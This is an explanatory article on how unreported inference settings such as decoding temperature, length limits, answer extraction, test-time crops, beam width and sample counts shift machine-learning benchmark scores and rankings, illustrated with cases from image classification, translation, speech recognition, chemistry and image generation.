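# Undisclosed inference settings and fair comparison in machine-learning benchmarks

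## What a benchmark score depends on

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers and companies run a trained model on the questions and publish the share it gets right. Other people use that score to compare models, to choose one to buy, or to judge how fast the field is moving. The score usually appears beside the names of the model and the benchmark, but it also depends on choices made by whoever ran the test. They decided how to present each question, how the model should pick its words, how long its output could be, how many attempts it had, and what counted as an answer.

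Inference is the running of a trained model, and inference settings are all the choices someone makes when running it on a test. Published reports often omit some of these settings, so two scores under the same benchmark name may come from different tests.

### One question, from prompt to percentage

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics, has 1,319 test problems in roughly the style of this invented one: "A shop sells eggs in boxes of six. Ana buys three boxes. How many eggs does she have?"

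Each question first goes through an evaluation harness, which is software that feeds a benchmark to a model, extracts the answers and scores them. The harness puts the question in a prompt with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, looked at how four harnesses present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. No two use the same wording. With one prompt, the model has to think step by step and finish with a line in a set format, while with another it only has to give the letter of the right option.

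The model then writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it draws one at random, and a number called the temperature sets how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values make the most probable token more likely to be picked, and higher values make the probabilities more equal. The formula is undefined at zero, so a temperature of zero means greedy decoding by convention.

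Suppose the model has written "3 boxes of 6 eggs makes" and three candidates remain. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Temperature 0 (greedy) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100% | 83% | 64% | 49% |
| 9 | 0% | 15% | 27% | 32% |
| 12 | 0% | 2% | 9% | 19% |

This model gets the sum wrong more than a third of the time at temperature 1 and never under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding isn't always better, because if 9 had been the most probable token, it would have produced 9 on every run, while sampling would sometimes have produced the correct answer, 18. Two related settings limit which tokens can be sampled. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

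A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and reusing it repeats the same random draws. Not every company that sells access to a model lets customers set the seed. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how models use software tools, fixed the seed wherever it could, but Anthropic offered no such setting, so it relied on a temperature of zero alone for the Claude models. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a company batches requests from different customers.

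Beam search is another way to get from probabilities to an answer. It keeps the best few partial outputs at each step, and the beam width is how many it keeps. Image classifiers can use extra computation through test-time augmentation, which means running the model on several altered copies of one picture and combining the answers. With language models, the most common way to use extra computation is to draw several outputs for each question, and the number drawn is called the sample count. Testers can score these outputs in different ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is the average success rate of a single try. A majority vote, written maj@k or cons@k, scores only the most common answer among k.

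A benchmark score also depends on the maximum length allowed for each reply. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and changed only this limit. With a limit of eight tokens, the model scored 0.08% because the software cut off every reply, almost always before it reached an answer. The score was 51.55% at 256 tokens and 93.18% at 1,024.

Once the model's reply is complete, the harness has to extract the answer from it. Verma scored a single frozen set of replies under three plausible extraction rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

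Averaging sounds too simple to go wrong, but somebody has to decide what to divide by. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one task whose scoring code dropped unreadable answers from the total. Google's Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000. Both were right, so its official score was 100%. Over all 1,000 questions it was 0.2%. The same audit has a compact way of writing the whole chain for a model m:

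S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

From the inside out, D is the dataset, P turns it into prompts, I runs the model on them, E extracts and scores the answers, and A averages the results. The final score S depends on all five, so changing any of them can change S even if the model stays the same.

A benchmark score depends partly on the inference engine and the provider, which are easy to overlook. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) defines an inference engine as standalone software that can load a model and generate text. Examples are vLLM and llama.cpp. A provider is a company that hosts a model and sells access to it. Two providers may serve the same model with different engines and different length limits.

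A model that works as an agent, taking actions over many steps, also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, prompts and a loop of actions. Such runs usually have a token budget too, which limits how much text the model may read and write on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a test of an agent evaluates the scaffold and the model together. The terms are still unsettled. Anthropic also calls a scaffold an "agent harness", while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines the scaffold as the instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness as the loop that calls the model. It acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model.

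### Disclosure, comparability and reproducibility

People who complain about benchmark scores often treat three different demands as one. Disclosure means that the testers say what they did. Comparability means that the settings behind two scores match, or differ for a stated reason. Reproducibility means that someone else can follow the published description and get the same result within a stated error.

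ACM, the main professional society for computing, used to define "reproduced" and "replicated" the opposite way round from other sciences, and swapped them in 2020. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when a different team obtains it "with stated precision" using the original team's materials, and replicated when the second team builds everything independently. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared contradictory definitions from six contexts and preferred the simpler distinction used in the science of measurement, between a repeat under the same conditions and a repeat under varied ones. ACM's phrase "stated precision" is useful because it allows a repeat to differ slightly from the original but requires someone to say how large a difference would count as a failure.

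In a hypothetical example, two companies, Alder and Birch, test their models on the same 1,000 questions. Alder reports a score of 71% and Birch reports 74%.

Suppose first that both reports disclose all their inference settings. Alder took one greedy answer per question, and Birch took a majority vote over 32 samples. The scores are still not comparable, because the three-point gap may come from the voting. And if Birch has since replaced the model but kept the product name, nobody can reproduce the 74% score.

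Now suppose that neither report mentions any settings, but both teams happened to run the same harness with its default settings. Because the settings match, comparing 71 with 74 is fair. However, readers can't know that, and they don't have the information they would need to repeat either run.

Or suppose each company releases a sealed program that runs its test with one command. Outsiders run both and reproduce the scores of 71% and 74% to within a point. But Alder's program still takes one answer and Birch's still takes a vote, and neither company has told anyone.

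The paper behind CyberMetric, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, specifies sampling at temperature 1.0, but the script released with it in effect runs greedy decoding. For one small cybersecurity model, Primus-Merged, scores under the two settings differed by 40 percentage points, and 274 of the 500 questions flipped between right and wrong. Much of the difference came from whether the model kept to the required answer format, and little from what it knew about security.

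Matching settings are not always the right goal, so the definition of comparability allows settings to differ for a stated reason. NAAIMES says that evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria, but that how they generate the outputs depends on what they want to learn. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a bad result under a bad prompt is weak evidence about what the model could do. Trying to get the best performance a model can give is called elicitation, and it conflicts directly with keeping settings uniform. Epoch AI notes that customising the software for each model makes direct comparison difficult and encourages testers to tune their set-up to the test. Both points seem right. A buyer choosing between two models for the same job has reason to want identical conditions, while someone asking whether any model can yet do a dangerous thing has reason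 to want the best conditions for each.

Of the three demands, disclosure comes first in practice, because a reader who knows the settings can check whether they match and try to repeat the result. It does not replace the other two. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 101,955 published results, treats the three separately. It also distinguishes results reported by the model's developer (first-party) from those reported by anyone else (third-party).

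### Why settings go unreported

When a report omits a setting, the reason is probably often that the testers didn't know about it, rather than that they wanted to hide it. Evaluation software sets many options by default. The four harnesses that Epoch AI examined had default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and a team that never opens the configuration file uses whichever default came with its harness.

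Providers set default values, and sometimes allow no others. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the researchers requested a temperature of zero for every model, but GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the setting and ran at their providers' defaults. Unusually, the settings table in *PAST-Bench* (2026) separates the values that the researchers' code sent from the defaults that a provider documents. A dash marks each setting for which the code sent nothing and the researchers could find no documented default, so only the provider could have supplied the value.

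Inference settings go unreported partly because of habit and lack of space. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop one of the most popular evaluation harnesses, compare the life of a benchmark to a game of telephone in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Researchers say they follow the set-up of an earlier paper, which released no code and described its own set-up loosely. They also leave out details they consider obvious. A results table has a column for the score but none for the length cap. Berriche and colleagues looked for 72 settings (nine for each of eight benchmarks) and could not recover 44 of them from the documentation alone.

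Companies also withhold settings because their test code is often tied to internal systems and awkward to release, and because publishing a prompt or scaffold that is part of the product helps competitors. Another reason is the wish for a better score. Biderman and colleagues write that evaluations "are not just scorecards: they are advertisements". A team that tries five prompts and keeps the best can sincerely regard the other four as mistakes and report only the one it kept. NAAIMES asks evaluators to do this kind of tuning on questions that they leave out of the final score, and to keep a record of what they discarded.

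### A conclusion or a decimal

Inference settings can clearly affect a benchmark score. It is harder to tell when an undisclosed setting changes a conclusion rather than just shifting the score slightly, but the history since 2012 can help.

Many changes to inference settings have little or no detectable effect on the score. *ToolFailBench* reran one model at a higher temperature, and its main score went from 75.47% to 75.60%. Verma raised the length cap on GSM8K from 1,024 tokens to 4,096, and seven of the 1,319 final answers changed. Epoch AI varied both prompt and temperature for an OpenAI open model on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

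Evaluation settings often shift some models' scores more than others', which can change the ranking. An equal shift would be fairly harmless, since the ranking would stay the same and a reader could subtract a constant. For example, a tester can score a multiple-choice question by reading the letter that the model writes, or by checking which letter the model assigns the highest probability. On one benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Both methods are ordinary, but Qwen3.6 is well ahead under the first and Gemma-4 under the second. When the auditors imposed one consistent set of choices across all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

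The largest scoring errors may not be the most damaging, because readers would notice them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on another benchmark in that audit because the benchmark's five-token limit was below the provider's minimum and every request failed. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Smaller shifts are harder to notice. Verma tested one model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, under three reasonable configurations, and its scores ranged from 75.2% to 77.2%. A two-point difference matters little if the rival model is ten points behind, but it can change which model ranks first if the gap is one point.

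## Image crops and beam widths, 2012 to 2019

During the 2010s, researchers in computer vision measured progress mainly on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with an annual contest. Entrants trained a model on about 1.2 million photographs and had it sort new ones into 1,000 categories. Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the model's first choice is wrong. Top-5 error, which decided the contest, is the share for which the right category is not among the model's five best guesses.

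### Ten crops or 144

The neural networks of the time usually took square images of 224 by 224 pixels. Photographs come in other shapes, so the tester had to decide which part of each one to show. Using a single crop takes the least computation. The tester shrinks the photograph until its shorter side measures 256 pixels, then cuts a square from the centre. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the contest in 2012, cut five squares (the four corners and the centre), added the mirror image of each, and averaged the network's probabilities over all ten. This multi-crop testing is the classic form of test-time augmentation.

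Averaging helps because a network makes somewhat different mistakes on different crops. Suppose the centre crop of a photograph of a Siberian husky shows mostly fur, and the network assigns 55% to "Eskimo dog" and 45% to "Siberian husky". A second crop includes the face, and the network assigns 80% to the husky. Averaging the two puts the husky ahead at 62.5%, without any change to the network itself.

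Google's entry, GoogLeNet, won in 2014 with far more looks than ten. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, resized each photograph to four sizes and took three squares from each (left, centre and right, or top, centre and bottom). From every square they made six pictures: the four corners, the centre, and the whole square shrunk to fit. With mirror images, that comes to 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 144 crops. They also trained seven versions of the network and averaged over those. Their paper breaks down what each step was worth on the validation photographs:

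| Models | Crops | Network runs per photograph | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.07% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.15% |
| 1 | 144 | 144 | 7.89% |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 8.09% |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 7.62% |
| 7 | 144 | 1,008 | 6.67% |

The top three rows describe one trained network. Using more crops lowers its error by 2.18 points with no further training. The first nine extra crops remove 0.92 points, and the next 134 remove only another 1.26.

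These amounts are large relative to the margins in the contest. GoogLeNet won with 6.67% error, ahead of the Oxford team VGG at 7.32% and a Microsoft team at 7.35%. If Google had run its seven models on one crop per image and its rivals had changed nothing, its error would have been about 8.09%, and it would have come third. Google's paper describes the cropping procedure in full, but a reader who saw only the ranking would probably have attributed the result to the network's design.

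The second-placed team's paper shows how much a comparison depends on what one chooses to match. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) compared single networks instead of whole contest entries. The team's best network had an error of 7.0%, against 7.9% for one GoogLeNet, which reverses the order of the contest. However, they trained this network after the contest closed, and the 7.0% combines two test procedures. One used 150 crops, which they considered comparable to Google's 144. The other, dense evaluation, slides the network across the whole uncropped picture and averages the results. With the crops alone, their network had a validation error of 7.4%, still lower than GoogLeNet's 7.89%, but by about half the reported margin.

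### How one crop became the convention

By 2015, careful papers were reporting several results for the same network under different test settings. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks and compared designs using what they called "standard 10-crop testing". For their best results, they switched to dense evaluation at five image sizes, which lowered their 152-layer network's top-5 error from 5.71% to 4.49%.

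It also cut the top-5 error of one of their 34-layer networks from 7.46% to 5.71%, the same as the 152-layer network's ten-crop error. A reader who compared those two figures, which come from different tables, would conclude that the extra 118 layers did not reduce top-5 error. Under matched settings, they reduced it by more than a percentage point with either procedure.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), Google's paper on Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, reported results for single crops, multiple crops and model ensembles in separate tables. Inception-v3 had a top-5 error of 5.6% with one crop, 4.48% with twelve and 4.2% with 144. The paper says that He's group had reported only ten-crop results in earlier work, which left a gap in the single-crop table.

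Even this careful paper has problems in how it reports other papers' results. Its multi-crop table swaps the headings for top-1 and top-5 error. Its single-crop table gives GoogLeNet a top-5 error of 9.2%, but GoogLeNet's own paper reports 10.07%. GoogLeNet's ten-crop error of 9.15% rounds to 9.2%, so the single-crop table may contain a ten-crop result, though a retrained network could also explain the difference.

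The follow-up, *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016), again sorted its results by number of crops, but its single-crop results leave out photographs on the contest organisers' blacklist, while its multi-crop and ensemble results cover all 50,000 validation photographs. The effect is probably small, since adding back the 1,762 blacklisted photographs raised the Inception-v3 team's top-5 error by roughly 0.1 points and top-1 error by about 0.2.

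Single-crop testing then spread. *Wider or Deeper* (2016) used it for every network in its main comparison except one older VGG model, for which it listed a ten-crop result. *High Frequency Residual Learning for Multi-Scale Image Classification* (2019) reported accuracy on "a single center crop" and described how it first resized the photographs. The software library PyTorch publishes accuracies for dozens of pre-trained networks in *Models and pre-trained weights*, with a note above the list that all of them come from single crops.

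Computing time was probably a major reason for using a single crop. Szegedy and colleagues had already conceded that aggressive cropping might be unnecessary in real applications, and Simonyan and Zisserman doubted that the gains justified the extra computation. A single crop is also the easiest setting for others to reproduce.

The term "single crop" does not specify the size of the crop. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), a sequel to the ResNet paper, tested the original 152-layer ResNet with a single 224-pixel crop and with a single 320-pixel crop. Top-1 error was 23.0% with the smaller crop and 21.3% with the larger. The paper argues that the smaller crop was unfair to the network, which had been trained on images enlarged to varying degrees, and that 320 pixels allowed a better comparison with Inception-v3, which used 299.

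The argument is reasonable, and crop size affects the result considerably. Inception-v3 had a top-1 error of 21.2%, so the ResNet was 1.8 points behind at one crop size and 0.1 behind at the other. The sequel's improvement to a 200-layer ResNet reduced error by 1.1 points, less than the 1.7 points from changing the crop. That comparison is fair because the paper tested both versions of the network at 320 pixels.

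PyTorch's documentation warns that there is no standard way to prepare an image, because the right way depends on how the network was trained. PyTorch packages the correct preparation with each set of weights, so a user who loads the network can also load its test settings.

### Beam search

A classifier makes one decision per photograph, whereas a translation model makes one for every word, and each decision affects the next. The probability of a whole translation y of a source x is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the source and the words already written:

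P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The obvious aim is to output the most probable translation, but checking every candidate is impossible because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows more than 10⁸⁹ twenty-word sentences. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step and never revises earlier choices, so it can produce a poor sentence.

Suppose a model is translating the French phrase "beau temps" into two English words, with these invented probabilities:

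| First word | Probability | Second word | Probability | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.6 | day | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Nice | 0.6 | weather | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Nice | 0.6 | one | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Lovely | 0.4 | weather | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Lovely | 0.4 | day | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks "Nice" because 0.6 is higher than 0.4. The most probable word after "Nice" is "day", so it produces "Nice day" with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

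Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both first words. At the second step it extends each in every possible way, giving the five phrases in the table, and keeps the best two, "Lovely weather" (0.36) and "Nice day" (0.24). Both are complete, so it outputs the higher-scoring one, "Lovely weather". For a longer sentence, it would keep extending and pruning, setting aside each candidate that reached an end marker.

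A beam width of 1 is greedy decoding. A wider beam takes more computation, roughly in proportion to its width, and may still miss the best sentence if that sentence begins with a word ranked too low to be kept at the first step.

Beam search also favours short sentences. Every extra word multiplies the total by a number below one, so a long translation can lose to a short one even if the model is surer of each of its words. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by a power of the length:

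score(y) = log P(y | x) / |y|^α

Here |y| is the number of words, and α sets the strength of the length normalisation. At α = 0 there is no normalisation, and at α = 1 the score is the average log-probability per word. For example, a three-word translation might have a total probability of 0.30, while a six-word one has a probability of 0.8 for each word, or about 0.26 in total. The shorter translation wins without normalisation, but the longer one wins if α is above about 0.15.

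Length normalisation can refer to several formulas. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) divided each candidate's log-probability by ((5 + |y|)/6)^α, which applies a milder correction to very short outputs. A paper that reports only "beam search with length normalisation" therefore omits the beam width, the formula and the value of α.

### When a wider beam makes the translation worse

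More image crops nearly always helped, so a reader could at least guess the direction of the error from an undisclosed crop count. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles showed that beam width had no such consistent effect on translation. They translated between English and four other languages in both directions, with beam widths from 1 to 1,000. Quality rose at first, then fell as the beam widened further. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech into English to about 30 for English into Romanian.

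Length normalisation raised the best quality in five of the eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in nearly all of them, but quality still dropped at larger widths. Koehn and Knowles found that this drop happened mainly because translations became too short.

A wider beam found outputs to which the model gave a higher probability, but the most probable output was often a bad translation. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) lists empty outputs and endless repetition among the known results of searching for the most probable text. Some researchers have since turned to choosing among many sampled outputs.

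An unreported beam width can therefore bias a comparison of published scores in either direction. A width of 5 may favor a model or put it at a disadvantage, depending on the language pair. Using the same width for both systems doesn't fully solve the problem, because that width may be close to the best for one and well above the best for the other. It is fairer to tune the width for each system on separate data and publish the chosen values.

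### BLEU and the settings signature

Two teams could report different scores for identical translations. The standard measure was BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words a system's translation shares with a human reference translation, lowers the result if the output is too short, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Before counting, a program splits both texts into words. It may treat "well-known" as one word or three pieces, and it may or may not distinguish capital letters from lowercase ones.

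Researchers often reported BLEU scores as if there were only one version of the measure, without stating the parameters they had used. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post scored the same outputs under commonly used configurations and found differences of up to 1.8 points. Researchers in this period often announced improvements smaller than that. Most of the variation came from differences in how they had split and cleaned up the reference translations.

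Post's remedy was a program called SacreBLEU. It fetches the standard test sets itself, takes a system's translations as ordinary text, and does all the splitting internally, following the scheme of the field's main annual competition. With each score it prints a signature, a short line of text that records:

- the test set and the language pair
- the number of reference translations
- whether capital letters counted
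- the method for splitting words
- the smoothing method, which deals with longer runs of words that never match
- the version of the program

A researcher can paste the line into a paper, and two scores with the same signature come from the same scoring procedure.

SacreBLEU generates its signature automatically, so disclosing the scoring settings takes almost no effort. In the notation of Berriche and colleagues, the signature fixes the extraction and averaging steps, E and A, but not the inference step, I. SacreBLEU receives only finished translations, so two BLEU scores with identical signatures can come from very different searches, such as one with a beam of 1 and another with a beam of 50. Authors had to report these search settings by hand, and conferences later began to ask for some of them in their checklists.

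### The same trouble in chemistry

Beam search is also common in retrosynthesis, the task of finding ingredients from which a chemist could make a given molecule. Many retrosynthesis models generate the ingredients as a string of characters, much as a translation model generates a sentence. They return a ranked list of suggestions. The usual score, top-k accuracy, is the share of test molecules for which the recorded ingredients appear among the first k suggestions.

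The score therefore depends on how the tester generates and cleans the list. If the same reaction appears three times in a model's first five suggestions, the model has made only three different guesses. Removing the repeats moves lower suggestions up, which can raise top-5 accuracy without any change to the model. Strings that don't describe a possible molecule also take up places on the list.

In *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus*, Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues (2023) argued that inconsistent comparisons of this kind had hidden real weaknesses and made progress look steady. Their Syntheseus library runs different models through one interface. They used it to retest several published models on the same data, treating repeated and invalid suggestions the same way for each model. The ranking of the leading models changed. This is stronger evidence than a change in any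 one score, because the original papers' claims were about how the models ranked.

### Speech recognition since 2020

Developers of systems that turn sound into text also adopted the 2010s practices of beam search and averaging over crops. In *The NTT DCASE2020 Challenge Task 6 System*, Koizumi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2020) captioned sound recordings with a beam width of 5, averaged over five random crops of each recording, and submitted ensembles of 12 to 50 models. They disclosed all these settings but did not measure what the beam or the crops contributed.

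Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026) uses it to measure how well a model reads English text from recordings of the electrical activity of a speaker's facial muscles. Gowda and colleagues had published a word error rate of 51.17% on these recordings and released their model. Madishetty kept the model's design, corrected the decoding, and got 40.63%, an improvement of 10.5 points.

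The argument that decoding was responsible relies on a second measure, phone error rate. This counts mistakes in individual speech sounds before a dictionary or language model turns the sounds into words, so changes to the word search cannot affect it. Madishetty's rebuilt model had a phone error rate of 39.02%, against the published 38.19%. The two models recognized sounds about equally well, so the gap in word errors should come from the later steps.

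Madishetty lists four things missing from the public release:

- **A blank penalty.** For each fraction of a second, the model outputs either a speech sound or a blank, and the blank dominates. A penalty on the blank lets more sounds through. On 200 validation sentences, raising it from 0 to 2 cut word error from 77.6% to 60.6%.
- **The rule for choosing a checkpoint,** a saved state of the model from some point in training. Choosing the state with the lowest phone error on the validation data, instead of the lowest validation loss (loss being the quantity that training tries to reduce), brought phone error on the test set down from 42.9% to 39.0%.
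- **A word list,** which Madishetty regenerated from the dictionary.
- **The acoustic scale,** the weight given to the sounds relative to the language model. For this model the best value turned out to be the default.

Choosing a checkpoint determines which model is tested, so it isn't an inference setting, and it also helped produce the match in phone error that the argument relies on. The public release, run without changes, gives a word error rate of about 75%, so nobody can reproduce the published 51.17% from it. Gowda and colleagues must have used settings they did not release, so the 10.5 points are the difference between results with Madishetty's settings and results with unknown ones. All the recordings come from one speaker, and the test set has 400 sentences.

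The case still shows how missing settings can inflate claims of progress. Madishetty's final system reached 18.53%, which is 32.6 points better than the published result. A better acoustic model accounts for 14.5 of those points. Another 7.6 came from combining two models and using a language model to choose among candidate sentences, and the remaining 10.5 came from correcting the baseline. Without that correction, a reader would have credited the new methods with all 32.6 points instead of 22.1.

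A contest entry from 2025 shows how irregular the effect of beam width can be. Li, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Seewo's Submission to MLC-SLM*, built a system to transcribe conversations in eleven languages and tried several widths on their development data, using a method that combines beam search with random sampling:

| Beam width | Length limit (tokens) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 13.61% |
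| 5 | 150 | 13.68% |
| 8 | 150 | 13.55% |
| 10 | 150 | 13.90% |
| 12 | 150 | 14.26% |
| 15 | 150 | 16.39% |
| 8 | 180 | 12.73% |

The differences among beam widths 2, 5 and 8 are tiny and may be due to chance, since the method is partly random. Above 8 the error rises, and at 15 it is almost three points worse. The result is similar to Koehn and Knowles's, but Li and colleagues had expected wider beams to help.

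In the last row, raising the length limit from 150 tokens to 180 cut the error by 0.82 points, more than any change in beam width between 2 and 12. Elsewhere the paper credits a final stage of reinforcement learning with lowering the error from 13.42% to 12.73%. The second figure matches the run with the longer limit. With the shorter limit, the same trained model scored no better than 13.55%, slightly worse than the figure reported before reinforcement learning. The table that reports the gain lists no decoding settings, so a reader can't tell which limit produced the 13.42%. If it was the shorter one, the length limit could account for the whole improvement.

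Other tests have found that beam width hardly matters in speech. Jinnai ran widths of 1, 5 and 20 as a baseline for a different decoding method. With loud background noise added, the error rate of Whisper-large-v3, a widely used model from OpenAI, moved by at most 0.1 points on three English test sets. A Japanese relative of Whisper moved by at most 0.4 points on three more. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, the results for six models were more mixed:

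| Model | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Distil-large-v3.5 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| S2T-small | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Whisper-small | 6.7% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Whisper-medium | 8.7% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| SeamlessM4T-v2 | 3.5% | 3.7% | 6.3% |

Beam width barely changes the error rates of the first three models, but it changes those of the other three, and in different directions. SeamlessM4T, a model from Meta, has the lowest error of the six at width 1 and the second highest at width 20. Whisper-small beats Whisper-medium by two points with greedy decoding and loses by 2.6 with the widest beam. A tester who tried only Whisper-large-v3 would conclude that beam width doesn't need to be reported.

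Two other measures in the same experiment, which reflect meaning more than exact wording, barely changed for any of these models. For SeamlessM4T, both improved slightly at width 20, while its word error rate nearly doubled. One plausible explanation is that a few transcripts contained long repetitions. Word error rate has no upper limit, so a few such transcripts can raise the average a lot.

In *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*, Rahman (2026) tested ten models with greedy decoding and, unlike most papers, checked whether that setting mattered. Rerunning Whisper-large-v3 on 100 recordings with a beam width of 5 changed word error by less than 1.5 points, and Rahman concluded that the choice of greedy decoding did not affect the rankings.

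That is probably right for most of the table, because the gaps are wide. Whisper-large-v3 gets about 90% of the words wrong on the main test set, while the three best models get between 43% and 48% wrong. But the top two, Meta's MMS-1B at 43.8% and SeamlessM4T at 44.0%, are only 0.2 points apart. The check covered neither of them, and SeamlessM4T is one of the models whose results depended strongly on beam width in Jinnai's experiment.

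## Sample counts, 2018 to 2022

Averaging over crops gives a classifier several views of an image that has one correct label. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers increasingly tested models that could produce many different outputs for the same input, such as pictures for a caption, paths for a moving car or programs for a specification. They had to decide how many outputs to draw and which to count.

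### The best of 512 pictures

In 2021 OpenAI introduced DALL-E, a model that draws pictures from captions. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) had the model draw 512 candidates for each picture used in a test. A second model scored how well each candidate matched the caption, and they kept the highest-scoring one. Each candidate takes 1,024 image tokens, so each finished picture required generating more than half a million tokens.

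Five people voted on each pair of pictures, one from DALL-E and one from DF-GAN, an earlier model. DALL-E's picture won 90.0% of the votes on realism and 93.3% on matching the caption. The paper states that a ranking model chose each DALL-E picture from 512 tries, but it describes no such ranking for DF-GAN. The vote therefore compared DF-GAN with a combination of DALL-E, a ranking model and 512 tries. The ranking model also selects for a good match with the caption, one of the two things people voted on. DALL-E might well have won with a single try, but the 93.3% doesn't show by how much.

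Ramesh and colleagues varied the number of candidates when they measured picture quality automatically. Scores improved clearly up to 32 candidates and only slowly after that.

Choosing the best of several outputs can by itself change which model looks better. In examples from *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a scoring program chose the best of three pictures from SD-XL, and the chosen pictures beat those from DALL-E 3, which otherwise followed captions better. DALL-E 3's results also improved when the same program chose from three of its pictures.

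*Distribution-Calibrated Candidate Selection for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) controls for the effect of the model by comparing the picture its ranking method picks from four candidates with one picked at random from the same four. Both pictures come from the same model and seeds, so any difference between them is due to the ranking.

### FID and the number of pictures

The sample count also affects the standard automatic measure of picture quality, even when nobody selects anything. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. The tester runs both sets through Inception-v3, the image classifier, and records a long list of numbers, called features, for each picture. FID then compares the averages and the spreads of the two sets:

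FID = ‖M_t − M_g‖² + Tr(C_t + C_g − 2(C_t C_g)^½)

M_t and M_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures, C_t and C_g are their covariance matrices (which record how the features vary together), and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and identical distributions score zero.

The tester has only N generated pictures, so the measured average differs from the model's true average by a random amount. Squaring makes every error positive, so the errors don't cancel out. For the first term of the formula, the expected excess is exactly Tr(C_g)/N, which shrinks as N grows and is larger for a model whose pictures vary more.

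Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the expected FID from N images is roughly the true FID plus K/N, where K is a constant that depends on the model. Some researchers used 50,000 images and others 10,000, so their scores were not comparable. Agreeing on one N doesn't fix the problem, because K still differs between models.

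Suppose model A has a true FID of 10 and a K of 50,000, while model B has a true FID of 11 and a K of 20,000 (all invented numbers):

| Pictures | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15.0 | 13.0 | B |
| 30,000 | 11.7 | 11.7 | tie |
| 50,000 | 11.0 | 11.4 | A |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 11.0 | A |

Chong and Forsyth trained two networks of identical design separately and found that the order of their FID scores reversed as the number of pictures, N, changed. Their remedy is to compute FID at several values of N, plot the results against 1/N, fit a straight line and read off the value where 1/N is zero. When they used 50,000 pictures to predict the FID at 100,000, the predictions were close to the measured values.

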